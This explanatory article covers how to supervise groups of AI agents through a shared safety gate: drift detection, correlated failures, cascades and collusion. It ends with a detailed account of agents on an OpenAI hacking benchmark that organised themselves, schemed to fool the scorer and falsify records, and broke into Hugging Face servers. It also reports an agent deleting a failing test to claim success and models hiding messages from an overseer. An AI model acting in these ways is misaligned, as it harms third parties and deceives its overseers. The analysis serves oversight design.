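# Supervising groups of autonomous agents through a common safety gate: detecting drift, escalating and stopping

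## What a common safety gate is and what drift means in a group of agents

A common safety gate is a checkpoint or authority that covers every member of a group of autonomous machines and can allow, hold or stop what they do. The machines may be software agents that buy goods or write code, or physical robots that search a stretch of ground. Most safety checks cover one machine or one action at a time. Groups are harder to check because their members influence one another, so the behaviour of the whole can change while each member still passes its own test. Engineers call this change drift when behaviour moves gradually away from a recorded baseline or a stated rule, with no single event marking the move.

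### Agents, groups and swarms

An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing each action and carrying it out through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Most current agents choose their actions using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Definitions of an agent vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) does not choose among them. It uses "autonomy" only to mean technical automation without a human in the loop, not independent will. The word has the same meaning here, so an agent acts without a person approving the action beforehand unless someone has built in that step.

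Several agents can work on one job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early product of this type, a research feature in which multiple agents running on the company's Claude models work on a complex topic. Many such groups have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. According to *InconLens* (2026), the orchestrator splits the user's request into intermediate goals, hands subtasks to specialised workers, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

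A group of peers has no orchestrator. Each agent decides what to do next from its own memory and the messages it receives, and any organisation in the group comes from those local decisions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, which draws on interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, OpenAI now trains some of its models for this: they sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another, and form their own structures to suit the task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 formed teams in this way without being prompted.

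In a robot swarm, many robots follow simple local rules with no leader, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions with one another and their surroundings. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems, which have fewer robots with stronger hardware and more complex algorithms. It also notes that robots can communicate without sending messages, as when one robot places an object on the ground and another finds it and reacts. Software agents can do much the same with a file. A shared channel is therefore anything through which members can influence one another, including messages, files, memory and common infrastructure, and a gate that reads only messages will miss some of that influence.

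These groups have grown quickly. In June 2025 Brown was still comparing AI agents to cavemen, isolated and without cooperation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated 8 September, reports a group of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents working on one mathematical problem. They sent 2.7 million messages before reaching a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. That averages eight or nine messages a second, far more than a person could read. Soni reported for Reuters on 17 September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were active at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts one team on one problem and Anthropic's counts every agent running on a platform.

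It is less clear that groups of this size will become normal. Understanding AI notes that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. It adds that Brown had no evidence that the mathematics problem needed 10,000 agents, when 1,000 might have done nearly as well. But it also cites a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time.

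### Three ways to supervise a group

Suppose a company runs fifty purchasing agents, one for each warehouse, that share a monthly budget of $4.2 million. Each agent may place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. Near the end of the month, $30,000 is left, and ten agents each place a $4,000 order within the same minute. Together the orders exceed the remaining budget by $10,000, but checking each agent separately finds nothing wrong because every order is within the $5,000 limit.

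The company could send all orders through one central gate before they reach suppliers. The gate keeps a running total, so it can hold the eighth order, which would exceed the budget. Its weakness is that everything depends on this one gate, which has to keep pace with the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as visibility that lets the responsible people interpret what agents do and intervene. According to the paper, adding agents makes oversight harder because there are more actions and messages to follow, and because no single agent's record is enough to understand what happened.

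Anthropic's platform gives some idea of how a central gate operates at large scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops slowly across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures, which come from the company, show that checking every action is feasible at this scale. The block rate doesn't measure how good the checking is, because a low rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lax.

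Alternatively, the company could appoint five supervisors, each responsible for ten agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a tree in which authority flows down, results flow up, and workers can escalate problems they can't resolve to their manager. Each supervisor needs to know only its own area, which reduces the load at any one point. But supervisors in separate branches can overspend together without any of them seeing it. If each of the five approves $8,000 when only $30,000 is left, they overspend by $10,000, and no supervisor's own records show a mistake. According to the guide, hierarchy preserves accountability as a group grows, but this seems right only if supervisors report upward before they approve and each level delegates no more authority than it intends to.

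The agents could also check one another. Under the definition in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), a way of making decisions ensures peer *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. Peer (*k* + 1)-oversight therefore defends against *k* colluding rogue agents, because they are too few to cause harm by themselves. If control over the purchases were divided so that any harmful order needed three agents, two colluding agents could not place one. Robots in a swarm can do something similar by comparing their neighbours' behaviour and voting on which of them is faulty.

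Checking by neighbours has no bottleneck and continues to work when individual agents fail, but nobody sees the state of the whole group. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists these drawbacks: behaviour is hard to trace, agents have inconsistent views of the situation, and coordination work grows with the square of the number of agents if they all message each other. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. Fifty copies of one model may also share a blind spot, in which case checks by additional copies add little.

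How a group is organised and how it is supervised are separate choices. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats centralised and decentralised coordination as the two ends of a range, and supervision can mix the two in similar ways. A swarm without a leader can still have a stop signal that reaches every robot. An orchestrator that can end the task is not necessarily a safety gate, because its job is to judge progress and it is itself an agent that can drift. Subgroup supervisors and neighbourhood checks amount to a common safety gate only if some authority or agreed procedure can halt the whole group.

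### Baselines, alarms and escalation

To detect drift, the company needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare with later behaviour. Suppose that over four ordinary weeks each of the fifty agents places ten orders a day at an average of $400, so the group spends about $200,000 a day. Then the average order begins to grow by 1% each working day, perhaps because the agents read one another's recommendations for a little extra stock in a common file. After ten working days the average order is $442. In a single warehouse that could look like a busy fortnight, but across all fifty it adds about $21,000 a day. This is group drift, a change that shows in the statistics of the whole group even if no single agent looks abnormal.

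The gate raises an alarm when daily spending passes $215,000, which happens on the eighth working day. The time between the start of the change and the alarm is the detection delay, during which the company spends about $74,000 above the baseline. If the growth had begun on the first of the month and nobody had acted, the budget would have run out on the nineteenth working day.

A threshold of $205,000 would bring the alarm forward to the third day and cut the extra spending to about $12,000. It would also cause false alarms, which are alarms with no real change behind them, on days when several warehouses happened to restock at once. A miss is a real change that sets off no alarm. If the average order crept up to $425 and stayed there, daily spending would settle at $212,500, and the alarm would never go off at the higher threshold. For a fixed measurement, lowering the threshold reduces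 misses and delay but causes more false alarms.

An alarm is useful only if it leads to action. Escalation means passing a case to a stronger measure or a higher authority when a stated condition holds. For example, the gate might respond to the first alarm by holding every order above $1,000 and notifying the purchasing manager, then hold all orders if the manager has not answered within two hours. Large groups of agents depend on such steps because people cannot follow the agents' work in real time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that when the US standards body NIST launched an initiative on agents in February 2026, it described meaningful real-time human oversight of long-running autonomous processes as impossible in practice. The paper also finds no published, validated measures of how well people oversee several agents at once. A regulator can therefore require human oversight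 of an agent group, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems, before anyone has a tested way to check compliance.

### Three changes that share the name drift

In writing about agents, "drift" refers to at least three different changes, and a gate that detects one can miss the others.

Sometimes "drift" means that the quality of the work falls, as when the purchasing agents misread stock lists or order the wrong parts more often in the third month than in the first. *Agent Drift* (2026) studies this kind of decline in a simulation of 847 workflows. It reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and drift in 53.2% of financial-analysis systems by 500 interactions. Because these figures come from a simulation, they are not estimates of how often deployed agents get worse.

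Drift can also mean movement away from a safety rule. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term constraint drift for the way a rule weakens as it passes through summaries, memory, delegation and tool calls. On their account, a rule has force only if it is available at the moment of action, attached to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against what the action really does, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. For example, one agent might summarise the rule "buy only from suppliers that the legal department has cleared" as "prefer cleared suppliers" in a handover note. The next agent treats this as a preference and orders from a cheaper firm that nobody has cleared, so the group breaks the rule even though each agent followed the instruction it received.

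In this case the quality of the work may even appear to improve, because the company pays less. Li and colleagues call this pattern utility-induced drift, in which an agent does better at its task by weakening a constraint. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success. A company that watched only costs and delivery times would see the change as an improvement. To discover that a rule was broken, someone has to look at the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, messages and actions during a task.

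The third use concerns how members interact: who talks to whom, how often they agree, and whose suggestions the others copy. For example, forty of the purchasing agents might begin to follow one agent's choices. Their orders could remain accurate and within every rule while the company came to depend on a single supplier. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which each of 1,000 agents had to choose between two meaningless options. The agents started to agree, even though neither option was right and they were not told to agree or rewarded for it.

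Whether that agreement is a fault depends on what the agents are for. It would save effort in a group that has to settle on a common format, but it would defeat the purpose of a group of supposedly independent reviewers. Many changes have innocent causes. Bossens and colleagues warn that a method that compares a robot's behaviour with its neighbours' can mistake the effects of slippery ground or an obstacle for a defect. Owners also change their agents on purpose. OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of their model during their work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and any baseline from before the switch would have been a doubtful guide to later behaviour.

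Drift is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault. When the purchasing alarm sounds on the eighth day, the manager may find that the main supplier has raised its prices by 8%. In that case, the agents are working properly and the baseline needs an update. Or the manager may open the common file, find notes from fifty agents encouraging one another to stock up, and hold their orders until someone has cleared the notes.

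## How a group fails when no single member would

The fifty purchasing agents overspent because they read one another's notes in a common file. A group can also fail in other ways while each member passes its own checks. The members may share a flaw, pass an error to one another, or take permitted actions that together cause harm. An agent may also take on another agent's goal, or skip a check because it assumes another agent has done it. A gate that catches one of these failures can miss the rest.

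### Members that share a flaw

Suppose the company has three AI reviewers check every invoice, and each misses 5% of the errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, an error gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Out of 10,000 faulty invoices, about one would get through.

If several agents reviewing invoices run on the same model with the same prompt, a layout that confuses one may confuse them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several members fail together because they share a model, a prompt, a tool or a flaw, even if they never communicate. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can defeat redundancy, which means adding spare parts or extra checks in case one fails. They trace the first guideline on modelling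 these failures to a 1975 US study of reactor safety.

The beta-factor model gives the simplest estimate. It divides each member's failures into a fraction β that has a shared cause and a remainder that is independent. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, β is 0.2, and 0.2 × 5% = 1% of errors get past all three reviewers through that cause. Each reviewer also misses 4% independently, so all three miss the same error by chance in another 0.04³, or 0.0064%, of cases. The total is just over 1%, about 80 times the figure for independent reviewers. About 100 of the 10,000 faulty invoices now get through, and a fourth reviewer of the same type would hardly help, because it would miss mostly the same ones.

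The model treats the reviewers as identical. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, explains that it also assumes a shared cause makes every component in the group fail at once. The model can therefore overstate the risk, because it can't represent a flaw that affects only two of the three reviewers.

The value of a fifth is only an illustration, but language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Neither result is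 an estimate of β, which depends on how often the models are wrong at the same time on the given task. But both suggest that buying reviewers from three companies gives less protection than it appears to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models' behaviour is related.

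Adding copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For *n* forecasters whose errors all have the same correlation ρ, the standard formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which gives 1.4 for ten agents when ρ is 0.68. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters. The ten agents as a group were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The group's score has a margin of error of 5.2 points, so this is evidence that the group gave no benefit, but it doesn't show that the group did worse.

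Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Suppose an upgrade cuts each reviewer's miss rate from 5% to 2% but raises β from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of errors that gets past all three reviewers would still be 1%. Testing any one reviewer would show a large improvement, even though the group was no safer. To detect this, the company would have to give all three reviewers the same known errors and count how often they missed the same ones.

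### Errors that spread through messages

Suppose one purchasing agent mistakenly reports in the common file that a supplier has gone bankrupt. Ten other agents read each note, and each has a 5% chance of believing the claim and repeating it in a note of its own. Each affected agent therefore affects 0.5 others on average, a number usually written *R*. Those agents affect 0.25 more on average, and so on. The total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), so the error reaches an average of two agents, including the first.

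If the chance of believing a note rises from 5% to 9%, *R* is 0.9 and a cascade reaches ten agents on average. At an *R* of 0.95, the average is twenty. With an *R* of 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop at three agents or fewer, while a few run to dozens, so a company that had seen several small cascades could easily and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

Having more agents read each note has the same effect as making the agents more gullible. If twenty agents read each note and each still has a 5% chance of believing it, *R* is 1 and the formula no longer applies. When *R* is above 1, a single error can reach a large part of the group. A test of one agent would not detect this change, because the agent's chance of believing a note is still 5%.

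The calculation assumes that every affected agent reaches the same average number of agents that haven't yet seen the claim, that agents decide independently, and that nobody corrects the error. In a group of fifty, a cascade runs out of new readers, so the true total is lower than the calculated one when *R* is close to 1. The true total could also be higher, for example if an agent treats hearing the same claim from three other agents as confirmation.

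Errors can also accumulate along a chain. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the original article from the new version. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a check on any one rewrite might let through. Current models probably lose less than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, but small losses still compound. Safety rules can weaken in the same way, which is the constraint drift that Li and colleagues describe.

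Studies of working systems also find that errors spread. *AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 execution logs message by message and reports that a single error could cascade until the whole system failed. In *MAADBench* (2026), failures caused by an earlier failure were one of the two dominant types for all five language models tested. Attackers can also spread harmful content this way. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which such content, introduced through one agent, spread through a network of up to a million agents in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size. In cases like these, a check on a single agent may show only that it passed on what it had received.

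### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Permitted disclosures of information can combine to cause harm, just as the ten permitted $4,000 orders together exceeded the remaining budget. Suppose a hospital runs three agents that answer researchers' questions. One may disclose patients' ages, another their dates of admission and the third their postcodes. The hospital's rules allow each disclosure because none identifies a patient on its own, but someone who obtains all three may be able to work out who a patient is. Checking each agent separately would miss this problem because each answer follows the rules.

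*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of groups of language-model agents, describes several failures of this type. Some involve disclosures that reveal a secret only when combined. The survey also cites work in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief. A gate that blocks false messages would let those reports through.

Automated rules can also react to one another. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other's prices, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Nobody was harmed, and each program was presumably working as its owner had set it up.

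A large group can also be likely to fail even when each member rarely does. Suppose that each of 100 agents independently refuses a harmful request 99% of the time. If the request goes to all of them, the chance that every agent refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, each agent would have to refuse about 99.99% of the time. Someone who tested a single agent on a few hundred requests could not tell a 99.9% refusal rate from a 99.99% one.

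This calculation assumes that each agent receives the request once, that all agents have the same refusal rate and decide independently, and that one acceptance is enough to cause the harm. Independence makes at least one acceptance more likely. If the 100 agents were copies that always decided alike, the chance would be only 1%, although if one accepted, all would. For the invoice reviewers, independence has the opposite effect, because an error got through only if all three missed it.

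A more diverse group is therefore not always safer. Diversity helps among reviewers, where harm requires every member to fail. Where one failure is enough, as with agents that can each release a payment, reducing the number of agents with that power, or requiring two of them to approve, is more useful.

### Taking on another agent's goal

A purchasing agent often deals with agents that work for someone else. Suppose it negotiates with a supplier's sales agent whose task is to clear a warehouse of old printers. After a dozen friendly messages, the purchasing agent begins to describe its own task as finding a deal that suits both sides, and it orders forty printers that nobody asked for. Because the price is within its limit and the supplier is approved, a check on the order finds nothing wrong unless the checker knows what the company wanted.

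In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using recent models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own private documents and its own principal, the person or organisation it works for. The researchers report that agents consistently put satisfying the other side above following their own principal's instructions. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days contradicted a warehouse record showing units available, but it still gave up on the purchase.

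In another scenario, a client's agent and a vendor's agent had to settle a claim over a service failure. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had broken its instructions by telling the client what caused the failure, and it scored only four out of ten for conduct. A gate that compared the two filings would have approved them.

These agents may have adopted the other side's goal, or they may only have failed to defend their own. A model trained to be agreeable might give way to anyone, and the company would see the same behaviour even if the agent's goal had not lastingly changed. In their survey, Yang and colleagues count interaction as having redirected an agent's goal only if a study names the objective that was supposed to hold and shows that the agent departed from it without authority. Lower accuracy or a change in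 reasoning is not enough. They find little direct evidence that meets this standard, and they say it is still unclear when influence from other agents changes goals persistently and when the effect is temporary. The vendor's disclosure clearly broke an instruction, but one negotiation can't show that the agent would go on favouring the client in the next.

### Checks that everyone leaves to someone else

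The last mechanism is agents relying on each other's checks, which can cause a failure without an error in any message or a conflict of interest. For example, a purchasing agent might approve a new supplier's bank details because a finance agent will look at them later, and the finance agent might approve them because the purchasing agent already has. If both checked independently and each missed 5% of errors, only 0.25% would get through. If one relied on the other's approval, 5% would get through. If each relied on the other, neither would check, and every error would get through. The record would show two approvals in every case, and a review of either agent would find that it had completed its step.

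Shekkizhar and colleagues found this type of gap in every configuration they studied. No agent in any of their runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about documents and systems on trust. One lead agent filed a report on the basis of "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", though it had opened none of the sources and was relying on text another agent had quoted. Another declared that an expert report had not been provided, when an agent it had never contacted had the report.

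Sometimes an agent makes the check but can't enforce the result. In a software-release task, a security agent flagged a malicious package and marked it as blocked, but the release engineer's agent shipped the code anyway. Only the release engineer's agent had the power to stop the release. A warning that another agent is free to ignore is not a gate, because a gate must both detect the danger and be able to stop the action.

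The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, which they acknowledge may have missed some behaviour, and they limit their claims to which failures occur, not how often. Still, because re-checking was absent from so many runs with recent models, the next generation is unlikely to close the gap by itself. Explicit design seems to work better. Agents were more likely to contact their colleagues when the task description named the documents that others held, and comparisons built into the procedure caught mismatches that the agents would otherwise have let pass.

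These gaps are hard to spot afterwards. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs by groups of agents often finish without an explicit error. In the same study, several language models that judged the same runs sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Failures can also be sorted by the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete.

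An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either model would have passed a test on the rules it had learned. Because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, the result shows that two individually correct agents can be incompatible, but not how common this is.

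Conflict in this broad sense can occur even when a negotiation appears to succeed. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded in their contract negotiations, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed possible joint gains. Neither side broke a rule, and neither principal would have had an obvious reason to complain.

Collusion is the hardest of the three for a gate to handle, because the agents appear to be cooperating. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude, which raised prices. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model in 26% of attempts without an overseer noticing. In the market scenarios run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, some models colluded in almost every market when a prompt encouraged it, others consistently refused, and none colluded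 without encouragement. So far, the tendency to collude seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

The five mechanisms are still needed alongside this division, because it doesn't cover every group failure. Three reviewers with the same blind spot, for example, are not miscoordinating, in conflict or colluding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report covers such cases separately, under the effects of networks that depend on a few similar models. The division does help in interpreting agreement between agents. The owner usually wants agreement in a team that shares a task, but agreement among bidders in an auction may itself be a failure.

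### How much of the blame belongs to the group

Many reported failures of agent groups have little to do with interaction. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks and reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. It identified 14 types of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Even with those models, changes to the design alone improved results by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another.

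Later studies have kept the list of failures but found it incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of these matched none of the 14 types. *MAADBench* had to add a category for mistakes that a single agent makes regardless of how the group is organised. Reasoning errors, which belong to this category, and the spread of earlier errors were the two dominant types of failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose the main cause of each failure from categories based on the same list. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

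Weak models cause some of the remaining failures. *MASLab* (2025) analysed one method for organising agents, run on a small 14-billion-parameter model. On two of the three tests, more than half of the errors occurred because the model didn't write its answer in the required format. A better model or a program that accepts more answer formats would remove these errors, and a safety gate would be the wrong tool for them.

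Groups also catch errors that a single agent would miss. The three invoice reviewers let through 1% of errors even when they share a fifth of their misses, while one reviewer alone lets through 5%. Cemri and colleagues found that explicit verifiers helped. In the sealed-bid auctions of Shekkizhar and colleagues, awarding the win to the highest authorised bid defeated agents that tried to deceive. Yang and colleagues warn against assuming that interaction always makes a system less secure, because the same arrangement can raise or lower the risk depending on the models and their roles. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report acknowledges that it almost entirely neglects the benefits of groups.

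*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites one study in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views, and another in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched groups at much lower cost. When a single agent can match a group, using the single agent is the simplest way to avoid group failures.

To tell whether the group caused a failure, researchers have to run the same task with a single agent or with the suspect connection removed. Yang and colleagues found 21 security evaluations in the survey for which a comparison with a single agent would have been informative, but only six included one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a related limitation, because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other's corrections just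 as often in successful runs, an alarm based on that behaviour would be of little use.

The same survey finds plenty of work on how harmful influence spreads and distorts group decisions, but little on failures that pass through shared resources, or on recovery once bad information has been copied into memories and files. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. We can therefore learn little from these evaluations about groups that organise themselves as they go, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

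## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the warnings that were missed

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack anything, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Supervision failed as well as isolation. In late May, an internal team saw some of the behaviour that led to the attack. On 27 June, staff learned that agents were leaving messages for one another, but let the test continue.

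Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

### How the agents found one another

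The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its internal tests.

An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for another way to pass. All the agents could download software from an internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

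The main board began late on 8 July (all times here are UTC), when one agent asked for help with a task it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. METR reports that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

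About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. This looks partly like common-cause failure, since copies of one model that meet the same obstacle are likely to try the same way around it. For example, METR believes that two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. But agents also copied each other. One inspected another agent's mailbox a few minutes after it appeared and adopted the idea.

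OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. Its models learn to work together through an official messaging tool, but some began to improvise other channels when that tool was unavailable, and training sometimes rewarded this. By the time of the test, the model had already learned the habit of leaving notes for other agents.

### A division of labour that nobody assigned

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], started to hand out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. METR roughly estimates that its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them.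 Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

A supervisor who had found and removed this agent on 9 July would have cut off about a fifth of the assignments. New coordinators also appeared when the group turned to a new project, so the group probably did not depend on any one leader.

The agents spent most of their effort trying to pass impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scoring program would examine their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. Much of what they did next was meant to get around this check. They looked for ways to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their own records, and interfere with the scoring. METR understands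 that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

The agents also developed rules for working together. Jobs had owners, and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering. These rules worked unevenly. When one owner went silent, another agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before taking over the job. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for these signatures.

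Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. A volunteer might shut down its own target to see whether an easier version would replace it, knowing it would almost certainly fail the task if the experiment did not work. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part, reasoning: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise. On 9 July another volunteer tried to force a restart of its own system and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning the whole board not to try it.

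This behaviour would be hard to catch by checking agents separately. An agent that gives up its own task to collect information for others leaves a failed run, and its score would show no sign of cheating. Any benefit goes to agents in other runs. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied.

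### From cheating to an attack

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 they ran their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

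Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, and each participant could have several. The labels showed 97 wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanting solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had received an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not check the labels closely, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own problem, and few needed to be told to join.

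The figure of over 90% describes agents that had already joined an unauthorised board and stayed on it. METR analysed only agents that used the board at some point, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same model would join an attack without having seen one under way.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and a few held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

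These refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents could still carry on. If 10% of the 533 agents had refused, about 480 would still have taken part. The veto worked only because the agent that wanted to send the email asked first and accepted the answer. The board was in effect a gate run by its own members, and it stopped one email but not the break-in.

No agent alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others thought they had no way to do it, although none looked for one. Some reported to the board instead. One agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but its message went only to the other agents. A clearly marked route to a human might have helped, but so few agents considered reporting that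 it would not have been a reliable safeguard.

Supervision did not end the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until a week later.

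### The warnings from May to July

The table lists what people or monitoring tools noticed at the time, and two periods for which OpenAI has reported no alert. The events come mainly from OpenAI's report, and the figures for the board come from METR's. The last column is an inference from those figures. Neither OpenAI nor METR has tested any of these measures.

| Date (2026) | What was seen, and by whom | What followed | Group measure that might have raised the alarm |
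|---|---|---|---|
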